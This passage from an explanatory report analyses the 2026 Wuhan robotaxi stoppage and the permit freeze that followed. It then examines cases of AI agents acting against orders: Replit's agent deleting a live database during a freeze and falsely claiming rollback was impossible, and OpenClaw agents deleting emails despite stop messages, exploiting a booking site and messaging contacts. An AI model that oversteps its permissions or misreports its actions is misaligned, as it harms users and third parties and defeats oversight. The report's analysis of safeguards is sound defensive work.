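| The server that supervises the cars fails | They have a signal but get no answers | Little, unless commands travel through a separate server | Good, because it matches the "network" message and the app's outdated trip status |
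| Permission to drive is not renewed | They all stop within a short time | Renew it, if the server that grants it still works | Good, for the same reasons |
| A faulty map or software update goes out | They stop when they detect the error | Send the previous version | Possible, but no report mentions an update |
| Dispatch fails | They finish their trips and get no new ones | Send any other command | Poor, because cars stopped in the middle of trips |
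| Someone sends a stop command | They obey it | Cancel it | Mixed, because it explains the sudden stops but not the long wait |

The shortage of remote staff in Wuhan was more likely a result of the stoppage than its cause, since no passenger described a car waiting for advice at a difficult junction. Too few remote staff can also stop many cars, though, as happened in San Francisco.

Expiring permissions could stop a whole fleet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each car's permission lasts 60 seconds and the car renews it every 20 seconds. If the server fails at 9:00, every car last renewed its permission within the previous 20 seconds, so all the permissions run out between 40 and 60 seconds after the failure. If the software responds by stopping each car in its lane, the whole fleet is stationary by 9:01, even though every camera, brake and engine works.

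A permission that lasts 30 minutes would give most cars time to finish the trip or find a parking space. But it would also let a car with a dangerous fault drive for up to half an hour after losing contact. A better solution is to keep the permission short and have the car drive to the nearest safe place to stop when it expires.

The passengers' accounts contain some clues. Zhou's car gave warnings for more than ten minutes before it stopped, which fits a worsening connection better than a sudden order from an engineer. Lu's car later drove to the roadside, so its sensors and steering worked by then. According to Wang, it moved only after the emergency system responded, which suggests it was waiting for a message from outside.

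If a stop command had halted the cars, the command channel would still have worked, and Baidu should have been able to cancel the order within minutes. Lu's long wait counts against this explanation, unless the company wanted to check each car before letting it move. Both explanations could also be true, since a hundred cars starting to send recorded data at the same time might have overloaded the server that was meant to release them. On the public evidence, a lost connection to a central server is the more likely cause, but a few passengers' memories are a weak basis for choosing between the two explanations.

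If either estimate of the fleet's size is right and most of the cars were on the road, the server failure did not stop the whole fleet, whichever server was involved. A fault limited to one group of servers, one software version or one part of the city would fit better than a fleet-wide one. Baidu could settle this by publishing where the cars were and when each one stopped.

### Did stopping prevent something worse?

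People in the industry told The Paper that the stop was deliberate and meant to keep passengers safe. This is the usual argument for a minimal risk condition, and it is a fair one when a car can no longer sense its surroundings or steer properly. About 100 cars stopped in evening traffic in a very large city, but the police reported no injuries.

The defence is weaker where other traffic is fast. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that some cars stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Suppose the lorry in front of a driver swerves and reveals a stopped taxi 40 metres ahead. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s².

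| Driver's speed | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 17 m | Stops 23 m short |
| 50 km/h | 35 m | Stops 5 m short |
| 60 km/h | 45 m | Hits the taxi at about 30 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 69 m | Hits the taxi at about 72 km/h |

A stopped taxi is mostly an obstruction on a city street, but on a fast road it seriously endangers the people in both the taxi and the car behind it. If the taxi kept moving at 40 km/h towards the next exit, a driver doing 80 km/h would need a gap of about 25 metres to slow to its speed, so a 40-metre gap would be enough.

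Stopping in a fast lane protects passengers from one danger but exposes them to being hit by other vehicles, so an operator would need a better rule even if traffic jams did not matter. ChinaEVHome describes a conflict between strict safety rules and urban traffic disruption, which leaves out the collisions.

Zhu told Wang that the cars should ideally have pulled over instead of stopping in active lanes. Whether they could have done so depends on what had failed. Lu's car eventually pulled over, and if it had lost only its connection, it could probably have done so an hour or two earlier. In that case, stopping in the lane was a design mistake.

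According to iFeng, a draft of China's new safety standard for automated driving, completed in June 2026, required cars to deal safely with an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance using only their onboard systems. The government approved the final standard on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The industry ministry's summary, in Inner Mongolia News's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), does not mention lost connections but refers to rules on when and how a car should enter a minimal risk condition. The standard also requires the software to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person.

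The ministry had begun work on the standard in 2025, so it was not simply a response to Wuhan. A Baidu subsidiary and 18 vehicle manufacturers helped to draft it, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

### The freeze on new permits

On 29 April 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that China had stopped issuing permits for cars that drive without human intervention (republished in The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). The report said companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to another city. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the ministries did not comment, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

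Earlier in April, officials from three government agencies had met representatives of the cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their safety monitoring. Carscoops, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that four agencies also told eight companies to inspect themselves. The companies can hardly look for the fault that occurred in Wuhan unless the authorities have privately told them what it was, though they can still check their emergency plans.

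The freeze affected Pony AI and WeRide, two of Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not stopped. Both kept their existing services running but could not expand them. Their shares fell by around 2% on the day of Bloomberg's report, and Baidu's fell by as much as 3.9%. If Baidu's cars stopped because they depended on central servers, its competitors' cars might have the same weakness. A short freeze may seem unfair to those competitors, but it limits the number of cars at risk while somebody checks.

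China had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024. CarExpert says a similar stoppage was the reason. Bloomberg, which is probably the better source, instead describes protests in Wuhan by residents who feared that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work.

The review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. One of the first went to Momenta, which announced on 21 July that it could test robotaxis in Shenzhen, according to Internet Info Agency's *Momenta Robotaxi Secures Shenzhen Road Testing Permit* (2026). Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) reports that Shenzhen had passed looser rules for driverless cars on 25 May, during the freeze. The government evidently wanted only to pause the industry's growth.

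The OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) says the stoppage prompted a proposed road safety law that sets out the responsibilities of driverless car manufacturers. A language model wrote this entry, so the link between the stoppage and the proposed law is uncertain.

Service took longer to resume in Wuhan. Apollo Go suspended it throughout the city on 1 April. Residents saw the company's cars on the road again from early July, some with a safety driver inside, and by 3 August people could order rides in three districts. FintecDaily reports that passengers completed trips in one of these districts, while in another the app accepted orders but no car came. The reopened areas were mostly on the outskirts, where the roads are simpler.

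In November, Wuhan officials said Apollo Go was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网. Baidu's report on the third quarter of 2026 did not mention Wuhan in its account of robotaxi progress, although the company had said a year earlier that each car's revenue there covered its direct running costs. Apollo Go kept growing elsewhere. It was present in 30 cities worldwide by October, and its driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in one quarter.

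## AI agents that acted against direct orders

Baidu's cars in Wuhan may have stopped because messages from a server never reached them. In two other cases, AI agents received their orders and acted against them. AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They can take actions, such as deleting a file, that a chatbot can only advise someone to take.

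### A live database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who sell subscription software, was building an app with Replit. Replit's agent writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. Lemkin was delighted at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he spent more than $600 beyond his monthly fee in three and a half days and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.

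He then declared a "code and action freeze". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, his instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent nevertheless ran commands that deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

When Lemkin asked about it, the agent confirmed that it had broken the freeze. It also wrongly said that the data was gone for good because Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore a database. Lemkin tried the rollback and wrote on 19 July that it had worked. Fortune (2025) credits him with recovering the data, while Fast Company, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Both may be right, since he used Replit's feature.

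On 20 July Lemkin tried to freeze the code again, and the agent broke the freeze in the first exchange of the day. He also said he had given an order eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr connects that order with the freeze, but The Register reports the remark alongside a complaint that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people, so the order may not have been about the deletion.

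The best-known explanation, that the agent "panicked" when database queries came back empty, comes from the agent's own replies. These are weak evidence, because a language model asked why it ran a command generates a plausible answer from the text in its context and has no reliable record of what caused the command. The agent had also just given a confident but false answer about the rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a post-mortem to find out exactly what had happened, according to PC Gamer.

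### Four messages that did not stop the deletions

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. She told it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

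The agent started deleting emails. Screenshots Yue posted show one command, labelled "Nuclear option", that was meant to trash every message from before 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the deletions continued. She could not stop them from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini running the agent and shut down its processes.

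Reports differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that it deleted the entire inbox, while Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that it deleted over 200 emails. It is unclear from the press reports whether Yue got the emails back. If the other commands also moved messages to the trash, she may have been able to restore them, since mail services usually keep deleted messages for a while.

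Yue had used the same instruction on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She said her real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the conversation, which removed her order. She was not certain that this was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings files, but might have missed something.

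### A note on the cupboard and a lock

An agent works in a loop. Software gives the model a text containing the user's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps, such as the contents of emails. If the text the model generates in response includes a command, the software runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

An order in the conversation makes forbidden commands less likely, but the model can still generate them. Other text in the conversation, such as the task itself or an error message that seems to need fixing, may make them more likely. In the clinic with the face-recognition door, such an order would be like a note asking staff not to open the medicine cupboard without permission. Most people would respect the note, but it would not physically prevent anyone from opening the cupboard.

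An AI agent logs in to a database through an account, and the database software checks that account's permissions before carrying out a command. If the account has read-only permission, the database rejects any deletion, regardless of what the conversation contained or how the model came to generate the command.

Lemkin's freeze was only a note, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze at the time. The app also used one database for both testing and live data, so the agent could access the real records whenever it worked on the app.

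The difference also matters for security because the text a model reads may come from strangers. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that an email could contain instructions that the agent follows, much as a printed sign redirected the drones in Burbano and colleagues' tests. Using an account that cannot delete anything protects the inbox from both an attacker's email and a forgotten order.

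Safeguards have to be on the system that could be harmed. In August 2026 Willison quoted a message from an OpenClaw agent that had been using an Australian gym's booking website. According to the message, the site did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation had made it. The agent tested this on whoever was first on the waiting list, and its own user moved from fourth place to third. A check in the gym's software would have stopped the agent and any person who tried the same thing.

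### How an order disappears from a long conversation

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation approaches this limit, many agents replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenClaw does this but keeps the most recent messages unchanged, according to its *Sessions and memory* documentation.

An order is easy to lose during compaction, which reduces a long conversation to a summary. As an invented example, suppose compaction starts when the conversation reaches 180,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a summary of 5,000. The user's order not to delete anything takes up 30 tokens, and each email takes up 500.

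| | Test inbox | Real inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 50 | 3,000 |
| Tokens needed to read them all | 25,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Emails read before the first compaction | No compaction | About 360 |

The summary is one thirty-sixth as long as the original. If every passage shrank in proportion, the order would take up less than one token, so it stays in the summary only if the summarizing model treats it as more important than nearly everything else.

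A summary of the conversation is more likely to include the task than the order, because almost every step concerns which emails are worth keeping. A prohibition may appear only once, at the start, and later steps don't refer to it while the agent is obeying it. The summary may then say that the user wants to clear out old emails but omit that she wanted to approve the deletions first.

A long conversation may be compacted many times, and each summary may omit the order. If the order has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten. The test inbox in the example never triggers compaction, so even a year of successful tests on it would not reveal this fault.

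A user can save the order in a file that the software adds back to the conversation after each compaction, which should stop the order from getting lost. After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote itself a rule of this kind, which required it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. The model can still act against a saved rule, because the rule is only text.

Compaction also cannot easily explain why Yue's later messages failed, because they were only minutes old. OpenClaw had a stop control outside the model. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue the software was programmed to recognize a plain "stop", but none of her messages consisted of that word alone, so they probably went to the model as ordinary text. The model may have received them late, if the software held new messages while a command was running, or it may have read them and generated more deletions anyway.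 The screenshots do not show which happened.

### One violation in a thousand actions

Even an agent that nearly always respects an order will probably break it if it acts often enough. Suppose it respects the order in 99.9% of its actions, and each action is independent of the others. The chance that it breaks the order at least once in 1,000 actions is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

| Actions that respect the order | At least one violation in 100 actions | In 1,000 actions | In 10,000 actions |
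|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An agent that takes ten times as many actions has to break the order about a tenth as often per action to keep the total risk the same. The same applies to ordinary mistakes. Shyamal Anadkat, a former engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the steps are independent, it completes all 20 without an error only 36% of the time.

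An agent's violations of an order are not independent of each other, because its actions in one conversation come from the same model and share much of the same text. The agent may follow the order every time while it is in the conversation, but once a summary leaves it out, every later action could violate it. Earlier violations also become part of the conversation, and the model may continue the pattern.

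Suppose an agent works in sessions of 1,000 actions and breaks an order once per session on average. If the violations are independent, 63% of sessions contain at least one. But the average would be the same if 99 out of 100 sessions had no violations and the agent lost the order in the last one, then broke it 100 times. Assuming independence would then greatly overstate how often sessions go wrong and understate how badly. A user of such an agent could easily see dozens of perfect sessions and decide to trust it with her real inbox.

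The number of violations is also a poor measure of the damage. A single command can erase a whole database, and one command in Yue's screenshots was labelled "Keep looping until we clear everything old". An agent that can undo each of its actions could disobey an order many times and do less harm.

### What changed, and what it costs

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". Within days Replit began giving each app two databases, one for testing and one for live data. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change the test database but can only read a copy of the live one. This restriction would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had ignored every order Lemkin gave.

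Changes to the structure of the test database still have to reach the live app. Replit flags those that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy and applies them only after the user approves. This adds a step to each release that involves such changes, and the app may go offline briefly. The user can also make mistakes. If the agent has renamed a column, for example, Replit asks the user to confirm the rename and drops the column's data if the user does not.

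Replit also improved its rollback feature and announced a planning mode, in which users can plan with the agent but it cannot change anything. SaaStr welcomed these steps but doubted that a planning mode was a true code freeze. A user who switches back to normal work again relies on the agent to follow instructions.

Requiring approval before deletion works only if software outside the agent holds the command until the user agrees. Yue had asked the agent to get her approval, but only in the conversation. How long approval takes depends on what the user has to approve. Approving 1,000 email deletions one at a time, at five seconds each, takes 83 minutes. If the agent instead presents one list and the software deletes only what is on it, the user might read the subject lines in half an hour. The user could also let the agent move emails to the trash freely and require approval only for emptying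 it, which would take seconds to approve.

Frequent requests also make approval less reliable. Someone who has approved 300 harmless deletions may not read the next request. Similarly, the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe had completed her route 73 times before the crash. Some users avoid the requests. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a setting named "dangerously-skip-permissions" that skips them. When Willison tried the setting with a new remote-control feature, he still had to approve every new action.

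Requiring approval is most disruptive for people who want an agent to work unattended. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, quoted by Goldman, described waking up to find that his agent had done eight hours of work. An agent that needs approval at 11 pm may do nothing more until morning. Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo would preserve most of the benefit, because the agent could still do work overnight that destroys nothing, such as reading documents and drafting plans.

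OpenClaw changed its stop control within days of Yue's post. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) list new phrases that halt the agent, including "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that", as well as stop words in several other languages. Two of the new phrases match what Yue had typed, although the notes do not mention her.

The new list would have helped her, but it still depends on exact wording, as the medical chatbots' advice sometimes did. It works only when a listed phrase is the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" might still go to the model. The match is strict because an agent that halted at every message containing "stop" would also halt when asked to find a bus stop. A stop button avoids this problem because it has only one meaning. The user can often also withdraw the agent's access in the mail account's settings. This works from a phone and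 does not depend on the agent's software, but it interrupts every task that needs the account.

### Did the users grant too much access?

Many people who commented on the two cases blamed the users. One reader of Tom's Hardware argued that nobody with experience lets any tool make changes directly to a live system. Yue called her own decision a "rookie mistake" and said the test inbox had given her too much confidence. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had acknowledged that the tool was unfinished, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

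The objection is weaker in Lemkin's case. Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" (making software by describing it to an AI) and promoted its tools to people with no coding skills. SaaStr had not realized that testing and live data shared a database. A professional programmer might have checked, but Replit had made the shared database the default for customers who were not programmers. Masad accepted in his reply that the product should have prevented the deletion.

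Lemkin could also have protected himself by keeping a separate copy of the records, or by using invented ones until the app was finished. He believed the agent when it wrongly said a rollback was impossible, although The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback would undo. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim. But SaaStr reports that the agent Replit supplied had no access to the company's internal documentation on backups, so it could not look this up.

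Yue had more control over what the agent could do. She installed OpenClaw herself, understood the technology far better than most users and could have withheld the right to delete. But Fortune (2026) notes that OpenClaw's website promised in its first sentence that it "clears your inbox", so she was using it as advertised. Too much access explains how the agent could delete her emails, but it does not excuse a stop control that failed to recognize "STOP OPENCLAW", a flaw that OpenClaw's developers could fix in days.

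Blaming the user also does not help the other people an agent affects. The Daily Star, citing Bloomberg, reports that software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw access to his messages, and it then began sending more than 500 unwanted messages to random contacts. Boyd could have granted less access, but the recipients had no say in that decision. A limit on how many messages a new agent can send before its owner approves more would have protected them even if Boyd had been careless.
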